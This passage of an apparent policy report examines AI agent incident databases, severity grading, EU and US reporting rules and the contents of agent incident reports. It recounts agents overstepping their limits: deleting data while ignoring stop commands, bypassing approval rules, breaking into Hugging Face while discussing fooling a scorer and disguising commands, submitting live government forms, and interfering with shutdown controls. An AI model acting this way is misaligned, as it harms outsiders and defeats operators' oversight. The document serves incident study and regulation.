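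That choice can mislead even careful users of the data. Giudici and colleagues calculate how unevenly incidents are spread across the five levels for each category of harm, and suggest that the results could help people choose which harms to examine first. Environmental harm has the highest index, at 0.4612. Under their formula, a category in which every incident had the same grade would score 0.4619, so environmental harm seems to rank first simply because nearly every incident has the lowest grade for it. It ranks last on their separate measure of severity. They warn that a high index does not mean greater severity, but that makes the index a poor guide to priorities.

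### Does the model grade like an expert?

In April 2025, Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had severity grades that differed from a human's by one or two points. These differences were more common for qualitative harms, such as damage to democratic norms, than for harms with numerical criteria.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more formal test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately graded ten incidents on the ten original kinds of harm, which gave 100 pairs of grades. Their agreement was 0.31, conventionally only "fair", on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. After discussing their differences, they agreed on final grades. Several language models matched those final grades at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other.

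The reviewers' agreement with each other, a kappa of 0.31, is a low standard, and the comparison probably favours the models. Each reviewer helped to set the final grades, so each would probably agree with them more than with the other reviewer's first attempt. Comparing the models with the reviewers' original grades would be fairer. Ten incidents are also too few to settle the question, and the test left out the three newer kinds of harm. However, the 0.31 may understate the reviewers' consistency, because if most grades are "negligible", a few disagreements can lower kappa a great deal.

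*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compared a model's answers with those of human raters on injuries from autonomous vehicles and on incidents involving chatbots. The paper calls this comparison a sanity check, because each topic had only three to six pairs of human raters. One rater agreed perfectly with the model on one of the chatbot questions, possibly because that rater had seen the model's answers.

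For now, the tracker's grades seem good enough for finding incidents worth reading about, but not for triggering a legal duty. The low agreement between the two experts is the more basic problem, because a better model cannot fix criteria that people interpret differently.

The scale also leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. It has no category for how far an agent exceeded its authority or whether anyone could undo what it did. The false homicide tip would probably rate as negligible for every kind of direct harm. Incidents involving agents are also a small part of the data. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident timeline*, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents, so a rise in the overall total could come from deepfakes alone.

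### The Agent Incident Registry

In September 2026, Kumar and colleagues published a registry built specifically for agent incidents. Each record has a permanent number, and the registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), describes the aim as "CVE for agent incidents". The curators searched 17 types of source, including security advisories, court records and press reports, and found 602 candidates. They looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, sources, quotations, vendors, dates and titles, and a person reviewed every suggested match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, each with at least one source that the curators retrieved and an exact quotation that supports the record. The statistics exclude another 52 leads that lack such a source.

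When criminals exploit a flaw that researchers have already disclosed, the attack gets a separate record only if it has its own source and raises a separate question about whether anyone was harmed.

Most usefully, the registry separates realised harm from demonstrated harm. Harm is realised only if a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. Replit's database deletion meets this test, but EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, does not because nobody documented harm to a customer. The paper describing EchoLeak nevertheless calls it a "real-world" exploit. Research can also cause realised harm. In one demonstration, researchers' code ran on the computers of 16 people who had not consented.

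Kumar and colleagues also record how each event became public:

| How it became public | Meaning | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | Somebody observed a real attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure | The system failed without an adversary | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure | Somebody reported a flaw in a product | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | Researchers showed what could go wrong | 86 | 3 (3%) |
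| **All** | | **487** | **184 (38%)** |

The 38% figure depends mostly on how many records of each kind the curators found. If they had added 200 more laboratory demonstrations in which nobody was hurt, it would have fallen to 27%, even though no agent had become safer.

The same problem explains the gap between fully autonomous systems (54% realised harm) and assistants (8%). Those figures come from the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, and splitting them by how they became public removes most of the difference:

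| How it became public | Assistants | Fully autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild or safety failure | 6 of 7 (86%) | 30 of 33 (91%) |
| Responsible disclosure or research demonstration | 1 of 76 (1%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |
| **All** | **7 of 83 (8%)** | **32 of 59 (54%)** |

More than half the records for fully autonomous systems came from real attacks and failures, compared with fewer than a tenth of those for assistants. If the assistant records had the same mix of origins as the autonomous ones, about 49% of them would involve realised harm, instead of 8%. Kumar and colleagues made a similar adjustment across the whole registry and got realised-harm rates of 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems.

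These adjusted figures do not show that autonomy is safe either. The 49% depends on only seven assistant records from real attacks and failures, and the registry still has no count of the runs that went well.

One website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and excluding those 75 raises the share with realised harm from 24% to 31%. The registry's curators work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose. They advise against using the registry to rank vendors.

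The registry can still reveal gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads. None of the tests covers failures without an attacker, such as the 92 safety failures, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a customer's database by mistake.

### How people lose control of agents

Wang and colleagues studied incidents that arose from interactions between AI agents and people. They searched all 3,754 records in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database for the names of 98 agent products, the "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. They found 979 records, or 950 after removing duplicates. They then read the sources and excluded 255 records that did not involve an agent, caused no actual failure or harm, or did not arise from an interaction with people, which left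 695 incidents.

The team checked 280 of the records that the search had not picked up and found 23 that should have been included. If that sample was typical, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, or a quarter of the true total. None of the 23 needed a new category, which suggests that the missed incidents affect the counts more than the list of categories.

The taxonomy has 12 types of failure in three stages, and an incident can belong to more than one type. An agent's autonomy is "high" if it took the lead and people only delegated, approved or watched, and "low" if a person was involved at each step.

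| Stage and type of failure | What goes wrong | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **During the interaction** | | | |
| Unclear role | People do not know they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 88 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | People cannot tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | People cannot see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | People cannot easily pause or limit it | 81 | 36 |
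| Boundary violation | It does more than the user asked | 261 | 91 |
| **When something is wrong** | | | |
| Undetected failure | An error spreads before anyone notices | 152 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | People see the problem too late to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Failed intervention | Attempts to stop it or hand over to a human do not work | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | People cannot undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
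| **Over time** | | | |
| Behavioural drift | It gradually departs from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 |
| Overextended authority | Permission given for one purpose carries over to others | 44 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People rely on it too much, emotionally or for judgement | 54 | 5 |

All 12 types occurred at both levels of autonomy, but often in different forms. With a chatbot, a failed intervention might mean that it continues unwanted sexual advances after the user objects. With a more autonomous agent, it can mean that the agent keeps acting while somebody tries to stop it. An employee at Meta watched an agent delete email and ignore repeated commands to stop. By the time she reached her computer and shut it down, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages.

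Wang and colleagues conclude that how a company sets up an agent affects what people can see, stop and undo, and that a better model may not fix a bad set-up. For example, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It then deleted and recreated an environment, which took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

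Their finding that the same 12 types cover both levels of autonomy is less certain. They developed the categories from a collection in which 65% of incidents had low autonomy, so categories suited to more autonomous agents may have been harder to find. Their definition of an agent is also broad. It includes an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin in a photograph, even though the tool did not pursue a goal over many steps. Most of the high-autonomy cases are also recent, so some differences between the two levels may reflect newer products or changes in what journalists cover.

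Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents and agreed fairly consistently, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.93 for the types of failure and 0.95 for autonomy. Other coders would probably agree less often, because these two had spent more than 16 rounds refining the definitions together. Even so, these values are far above the 0.31 for severity, which suggests that people filling in a report form would classify the type of failure more reliably than its severity.

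### Smaller lists of agent incidents

The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database is much narrower. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reported in October that the database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including unauthorised deletions of files and databases, cyber intrusions, financial transactions and agents that interfered with the controls for shutting them down. It also says that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents had uploaded users' images to outside platforms. Counting each case separately would more than double the size of the database.

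METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws on disclosures by AI companies, including 21 incidents from reports that Anthropic published about its own models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour and grades the severity of each incident. Many of the public descriptions were so brief that grading was difficult, and METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or notice.

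### What all of them miss

The largest gap in the databases is the lack of company logs. A news report can establish that a database disappeared, but usually not which instructions the agent had received or what it tried first. Wang and colleagues found that neither AIAAIC nor the AI Incident Database records how many actions the agent took between the last human input and the harm, or whether someone had to approve them at any point. Even logs would not reveal everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

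Near misses are also scarce, even in the databases that accept them. In the Agent Incident Registry, only five of the 92 failures without an adversary caused no harm. If agents are like aircraft or medical devices, harmless failures should greatly outnumber harmful ones, so most near misses probably go unrecorded.

The databases rarely record what an agent was allowed to do. The Agent Incident Registry has a field for the tools an agent could access, but it is "unknown" in all 487 records. Information about the agent's authority and whether its actions could be undone was too incomplete for Kumar and colleagues to analyse. In 390 records, the sources did not indicate whether a safeguard had worked. Public sources therefore seem unable to supply these facts even when a database has a field for them, and the companies that set the permissions would have to provide them.

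Finally, none of the databases has a denominator for its incident counts, such as the number of tasks agents performed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* explains that a count of incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often it causes harm and how likely people are to report the harm. If agent use tripled in a year while the rate of harm per task halved and people reported the same share of incidents, the database would show 50% more incidents.

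## Reporting rules and official definitions in the EU and the United States

Developers hold most of the logs and permission records that AI incident databases lack, and a law can require them to hand some over. The EU and three US states have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents. The definitions in these laws exclude most agent incidents so far. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that no agent "breakout" has clearly met the definition in the state laws. Three US federal agencies have published a definition that fits agents much better, but nobody is required to follow it.

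### Who must report what, and by when

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Providers of such models that have signed it | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | As for Article 55 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | As for Article 55 |
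| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | The authority of the country where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
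| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Essentially as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Beginning of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially as in California | State authorities | 72 hours | Beginning of 2027 |

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's law sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Both thresholds are meant to cover only the largest developers, so neither law places a duty on a shop that uses a purchasing agent or a firm that builds an agent on another company's model.

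Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The rules that define these systems and set their requirements were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU has postponed them. They will apply to most high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and to those built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Until then, Article 73 will apply to almost nothing. Even afterwards, it will not cover many agents, because a coding agent is not high-risk just because it can delete a database.

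Article 73 requires a provider to investigate a serious incident. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule would suit agents well, because it could mean preserving the old instructions and tool settings, which a developer might otherwise overwrite within hours.

The code of practice turns "without undue delay" into a number of days. It is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, and companies can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55. Signatories count from the day they learn that their model was involved:

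- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights

These deadlines seem to follow urgency more than severity, since few people would call a power cut worse than a death. This is reasonable because a regulator that hears about a power cut early may still be able to limit the damage, but it makes the deadlines an unreliable ranking of harms. Signatories send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

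The state laws use the term "critical safety incident". California's law lists four kinds:

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and a death or injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

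A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined incidents more broadly than California's law. It included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments aligned the definition with California's. The earlier wording would have described many agent incidents quite well, although developers could still have argued about how much evidence of increased risk a small incident provides.

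### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. As Fischer and Presta point out, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face arguably led to none of these.

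Rights and property leave the most room for argument. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so an exposure of personal data could count, but Hugging Face reported only that the agents had reached one set of its customers' assets. It is also unclear whether copying a customer's files harms the customer's property if the originals remain.

The breach looks much more clearly reportable under the code of practice, which names cyberattacks. European Commission guidelines also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, though Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines are not binding. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

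Another dispute is whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). OpenAI attributes the breach mainly to a research prototype it never intended to release, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market.

The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing that a company deliberately sets up outside the laboratory to gather data. OpenAI meant its agents to stay isolated, so their attack on a real company does not seem to fit that definition. A better argument for reporting comes from Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. It would be odd for that duty to cover development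 if no accident during development could ever be reportable. Treating such accidents as reportable also seems closer to the purpose of the law, because an agent that escapes from a test can harm outsiders as much as one that is on sale. Still, the wording of the exemption would give a developer a serious defence.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach anyway, so the regulator learned of it without having to settle either dispute. Settling them will matter more when a company would prefer not to report an incident.

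California officials said the breach fell below their threshold. Nobody was hurt and no catastrophe followed, so only the provision on deception could apply, and part of it arguably does. METR found agents discussing how to fool the automated scorer and disguising some of their commands, and the benchmark was designed to test whether models could write attacks, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. But the deception must also show a materially higher risk of a catastrophe. An attack that wound down after about a day, with no lasting damage reported, is weak evidence of a risk to 50 lives or $1 billion in property. However, hundreds of agents cooperating to attack an outside company are a plausible early sign of something much worse.

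The officials' reading is defensible, but "materially" leaves much to judgement, and the developer is the first to judge. If it decides that an event falls below the threshold, the state may never hear of it. New York and Illinois will have the same problem. Their deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, but a shorter deadline doesn't help if the developer decides that the event isn't reportable.

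### The AI Office's questions

The AI Office gained the power to enforce Article 55 on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the breach. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, links the requests to the Hugging Face breach and to a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged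 the documents both companies had already voluntarily disclosed insufficient. The August requests may be the ones Virkkunen described.

A request for information is the mildest of the Commission's available powers, though Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and Euronews both call this one an investigation. The Commission, of which the AI Office is part, can also evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. No formal finding or fine appears to have followed by early December 2026.

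Bot Mutiny describes the companies' disclosures as voluntary, which leaves open whether the companies were required to report. If the requests produce the missing facts, the AI Office may never have to decide that question. That would handle these two incidents efficiently, but other developers still wouldn't know what they have to report.

The episode also shows the problem with a vague reporting duty. Article 55 requires "relevant information" about a serious incident. OpenAI published a technical report and let outsiders investigate, but the regulator still lacked facts it wanted. The code of practice is more specific and calls for details such as the chain of events, the model involved, the harm, the victims and related near misses. A company working through those fields would at least have known which questions it had not answered.

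### What counts as a control incident

Fischer and Presta write that the United States has no federal law that clearly requires a company to report a breakout. The main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that somebody intentionally gained unauthorised access, and it is hard to say whose intention counts when an agent acts by itself. Most of the reported attacks did not expose personal data, so laws about personal data breaches would often not apply either.

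Fischer and Presta also describe a case in which Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. If a law requires only developers to report incidents, the laboratory could know about such an attack first and have no obligation to report it.

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance that covers laboratories and developers, and they say it may also apply to businesses that deploy agents. The guidance defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. These limits may define the scope of the task or keep humans in charge, and they may be explicit or implicit. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary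 directed the agent to take it.

Under the guidance, an event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. An agent that switches off its monitoring software can meet the definition even if it does nothing else and an engineer notices within a minute. The press release by NSA (2026) describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that relied on the press release might not report the disabled monitor. The two versions also differ over whose wishes count. Suppose a shop's agent may refund at most €100, and it grants an honest customer's request for €500. The refund is what the user wanted, but it breaks the operator's limit. The guidance gives the better test here because the operator sets the limits.

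A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an agent tried to send a password to an outside server and a network filter blocked it, most graders would probably call that a control near miss. An ordinary near miss is defined by the harm that almost happened, so an event can be both a control incident and an ordinary near miss if an agent broke through its limits but hurt nobody.

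An agent that sends €40,000 to the wrong supplier without exceeding its authority has still lost its owner's money. This is an incident under the OECD's definition but probably not a control incident under the federal one. A reporting system built only on the federal definition would therefore miss costly mistakes by agents that stayed within their permissions.

### The difference from a cybersecurity incident

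US law defines a cybersecurity incident, in short, as an event that endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates the law or security policies. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that the AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as in the Hugging Face breach, where agents exceeded their limits and broke into another company's systems.

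A control incident can also fall outside computer security. The agencies' examples include agents that operate physical equipment in unauthorised ways, contact outsiders without permission or make unauthorised financial transactions. A company that sent all its agent problems to its security team could miss these incidents, because that team would be looking for intruders and stolen data.

The visa applications are a good example of an event the definition covers. Nobody had instructed the model to leave its practice form for the live State Department website. The limit was at least implicit, because a practice form would be pointless if the model could use the real one. Hoefer also considers this close to the federal definition and notes that it was not a conventional intrusion. The definition leaves "significant" open, so it is still doubtful whether incomplete applications that nobody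 processed qualify, though twenty over several months make a stronger case than one would.

By contrast, the Chinese espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent was not a control incident, however much damage it did, because people directed the agent to attack and its actions were therefore instructed. The guidance gives prompt injection as another example of instructed action.

The exclusion makes sense for deciding what to fix, because an agent that obeys a hostile web page needs better protection from strangers' instructions, while one that nobody misled needs firmer limits on its own actions. It works less well for deciding what to report in the first few hours, because a company may need days to find out whether hidden text influenced its agent. The guidance excludes only incidents whose *primary* cause is actions directed by an adversary, which leaves room for mixed cases,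 such as an agent that goes further than its attacker asked.

It is also unclear how the exclusion applies when agents direct each other. Many of the agents that METR sampled after the Hugging Face breach had assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. If that agent counted as an adversarial source, the others would count as acting on instructions, and most of the breach would fall outside the definition. Judging all of one operator's agents together seems more sensible, and the phrase "one or more" agents supports that.

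The false homicide tip is harder to classify. Anthropic's instructions to invent tasks on random web pages arguably covered filling in a police form, but any reasonable operator has an implicit policy against sending the police false information. Two careful people could therefore disagree about the classification even if they had all the logs.

### Each company's own severity scores

NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to score the severity of both control incidents and near misses, but leave a common scoring method to future work. They also say that some of their recommended practices may apply only at certain severity levels.

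Until a common method exists, each company's own scale can determine how much of the guidance it follows. One developer might grade the visa applications as level 1 and write an internal note, while another might grade them as level 3 and tell the public, and both could say they had followed the guidance. The agencies also invite companies to share information with them about control incidents and near misses, but the grades they received would not be comparable.

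Starting this way is still defensible. Nobody has much experience of grading control incidents, and if the agencies fixed a common scale too early, it might be as hard to revise as the databases' older taxonomies. Companies' own criteria could provide material for a better scale if the companies publish them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting in May that brought together more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. NIST's plans include updating its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users.

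### What the guidance offers victims

Of the ten practices in the agencies' guidance, one is to coordinate with affected parties, and another includes setting up a channel for outsiders to report control incidents to the company. The guidance therefore does address victims, although Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that it leaves them dangerously exposed. If OpenAI had coordinated with affected parties over the Medicare portal, Services Australia would not have learned of the breach from an email to a public inbox.

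But the criticism is fair in an important respect. The guidance is written mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and it protects outsiders only if those organisations choose to follow it. Victims also need to know which company to contact before they can use a reporting channel, and Hugging Face did not know whose models were responsible when it disclosed its breach. An organisation in that position needs a public authority that can ask all the likely developers at once.

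### The White House process

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, wants developers to report incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that in mid-October 2026 the task force asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how developers should report them. The task force is looking at a wider range of events than the guidance covers, including hacks and jailbreaks, in which a person tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. The espionage campaign would presumably fall under this process even though it was not a control incident.

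"Immediately" is stricter than any of the legal deadlines, but it leaves open when the time limit begins. Hoefer distinguishes when an incident happens, when the company detects it and when the company reports it. Anthropic's model sent the false tip on 18 July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police on 7 October. The notice would probably have met a 15-day limit counted from detection and missed a 72-hour one. It came 81 days after the event, so it would have missed both limits if they were counted from then.

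Companies may also be reluctant to write much down because, as Hoefer observes, a candid report can show a plaintiff or a prosecutor what a company knew and when. California's law reduces this worry by exempting incident reports from public records requests. Instead, the state's emergency office is to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. If breakouts keep falling below the threshold, those summaries will contain little about agents.

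In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Fischer and Presta describe as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. If those controls include thorough logging, they could preserve the evidence needed for a good incident report, but they would not determine which incidents companies must report.

### A threshold is a scale with two levels

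A legal threshold is a severity scale with only two levels, reportable and not reportable. The table applies three of the definitions to five incidents from 2025 and 2026, based only on the wording of each definition. It does not account for where the incident happened or whether the law covered the company involved at the time.

| Incident | US guidance: control incident | AI Act: serious incident | California: critical safety incident |
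|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | Probably: the agent ignored a freeze | Unlikely: the user recovered the data | No |
| Hugging Face breach | Yes | Disputed | No, according to state officials |
| Medicare portal | Yes | Unlikely: no known access to individual patient records | No |
| Visa applications | Probably | No | No |
| False homicide tip | Unclear: the model was told to invent tasks | No | No |

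Two of the five incidents are clearly control incidents and two more probably are, but none clearly meets either legal definition. This is because the laws mainly cover severe harm, whereas the guidance covers agents that exceed their limits. In most known agent incidents, the agent exceeded its limits without causing severe harm.

A high threshold keeps the number of reports small enough for officials to read and spares companies from reporting every minor error, such as a misdirected email. A lawmaker could also reasonably want to limit a legal duty, backed by penalties, to events that clearly warrant it.

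The states have set their reporting thresholds very high by the standards of other industries. On the nuclear scale, a single death from radiation puts an event at Level 4, so a nuclear regulator with a rule like California's would receive few reports of less severe events. Medical device manufacturers must report even a harmless malfunction if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Only the deception provision in California's definition can apply before anyone is harmed, and even that requires evidence of a catastrophic risk.

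A two-level scale also prevents officials from distinguishing an incident just below the reporting threshold from a trivial one, because neither produces a report. California's law gives the same grade to the Hugging Face breach, in which hundreds of agents attacked another company, and the false homicide tip, a single form that was marked as spam. Someone judging agents' behavior in 2026 by reports under that law could easily conclude that there had been no incidents.

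## What a shared agent incident report should contain and who should receive it

Lower legal thresholds would bring regulators more reports about agents, but they would help only if they contained the right facts and reached somebody able to act on them. Several groups have proposed forms for reporting AI incidents in general, and two have listed what a report about an agent should contain. Their lists include facts that the general forms mostly leave out, such as which tools the agent used and whose permissions it had.

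### What the general forms share

The OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria in 2025. Dixon and Frase (2025) listed components for incident reporting in *AI Incidents*, a paper for CSET, the Georgetown research centre. They based the list partly on reporting in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. Sidhu and colleagues compare the framework and the list with the European Commission's templates and add their own template.

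| Topic | OECD | CSET | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Timeline | Start and end dates | Start, detection and end dates, each marked known, estimated or unknown |
| System | How people were using it, its autonomy, whether several systems interacted | Standard documents describing the system, the model and its training data | Name and version, intended and actual use, autonomy, connected tools |
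| Cause | Direct or contributing; failures of data, model or system; misuse, human error or overreliance | Technical factors and other factors, recorded separately | Suspected factors, including gaps in governance |
| Harm | Type and severity | Seven types, plus severity factors such as duration and whether anyone can repair the harm | Type and economic damage |
| Who suffered it | Groups such as children, businesses or trade unions | Users or non-users, and how many people | Numbers of users and non-users |

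The three forms agree on the main topics, so a shared form could build on them. They differ more in what they would record about a particular incident. CSET's technical documents describe a model in general, so they would be the same for the 20 visa applications as for a run in which nothing went wrong. But CSET also includes "optionality", which is whether people could challenge the system's output or opt out. This would record the important fact that Services Australia and Hugging Face never agreed to take part in a test.

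Incident reports should also count affected non-users, for the same reason. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's form focuses on users when it asks who was affected. That focus could miss victims such as Hugging Face, which was not using OpenAI's agents when they attacked it.

### What only the agent lists contain

Ezell and colleagues recommend including activity logs, system documentation, and details of the tools. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to produce a list of 17 elements. They wrote the list for attacks on agents, but say that parts of it could also describe incidents that agents cause.

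| Field | Ezell and colleagues | Pustozerova and colleagues | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Actions attempted, information returned, errors | Exact tools, inputs and responses | Whether the agent tried the practice visa form first |
| Memory | Data that a tool stores about the user | Everything the agent read or wrote | Whether somebody planted a false instruction weeks earlier |
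| Permissions | How the agent obtained access | The identity it used, its login tokens and the limits of trust between components | Whether it borrowed an engineer's access |
| Autonomy | No separate field | The level planned and the level in practice | Whether a required approval took place |
| Delegation | No separate field | The chain back to the person or agent that started the task | Which agent assigned the attack on Hugging Face |
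| Other agents | Logs from every model in the system | The planned and actual set-up, and all messages | That agents meant to be isolated were in contact |

Neither list has fields for the amount of harm or the number of victims, so a shared form needs both the general topics and the agent fields.

The second list separates what the designers planned from what happened, which is its most useful feature. An agent may have access to 40 tools and use only two. A rule may require a human to approve every payment, even though the human has told the agent to approve everything itself.

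A log may record only that the agent clicked at a certain point on a screen, so someone has to translate the click into an action, such as "approved the payment", before an investigator can use it. The report should identify any login token by a label and list what it gave access to, because a reader could use a copy of a working token to get into the system.

### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an agent incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to the job, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are visible failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting, though the term does not imply that an agent thinks like a person. In the framework,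 system and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which directly causes the incident.

The next table applies this to the visa applications. The two contextual causes follow from the public accounts, but the others are only possibilities.

| Kind of cause | What may have contributed | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training rewarded completing a form more than stopping to report a problem | Training records, and repeated tests on other versions |
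| Context | The practice form failed to load | The browser's error log |
| Context | The model could reach the live State Department site | Network and tool settings |
| Cognitive: observation | The model overlooked the change of web address | The pages it received and its written reasoning |
| Cognitive: understanding | It noticed the address but treated the site as part of the exercise | Its written reasoning |
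| Cognitive: decision | It recognised a real government site and submitted the form anyway | Its written reasoning |

The cases in the last three rows would look identical to the State Department, which received the same form each time, but they need different fixes. A clearer warning on the page might help if the model overlooked the address, but would do little if the model had identified the site as real. Blocking the live site would have prevented the submission in all three cases.

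Outsiders can rarely determine an incident's cause in this much detail. When Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, public information showed that its filters had failed, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the attacker's hidden instructions for the user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Even a complete log might not settle this, because a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

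The framework also has no separate place for management decisions, such as Anthropic's decision to run the exercise behind the false homicide tip. An analyst could file that decision under "task definition", but the label would not show who approved the exercise or what checks it went through. The template by Sidhu and colleagues lists organisational context and governance gaps among the possible causes, and a shared report should do the same.

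### A first report and a fuller one

Nobody can finish such an analysis on the first day, so Sidhu and colleagues propose a series of initial, follow-up and final reports linked by one reference number. The next table adapts their template and adds the most important fields about agents.

| Field | First report | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Name, role and contact details | The number of the first report |
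| Time | When somebody noticed, roughly when it began, whether it is continuing | When the agent's activity ended, when the harm ended, when each victim heard |
| Events | What the agent visibly did | The sequence of actions, reconstructed from logs |
| System | Product, and model if known | Exact versions, instructions, tools and recent changes |
| Authority | What the agent was supposed to be able to do | What it could do and did, under whose identity, and who delegated the task |
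| Harm | Type, rough size and possible victims | Confirmed losses and numbers, and what the victims recovered |
| Containment | Whether somebody has stopped the agent and cancelled its access | The repair, and evidence that it works |
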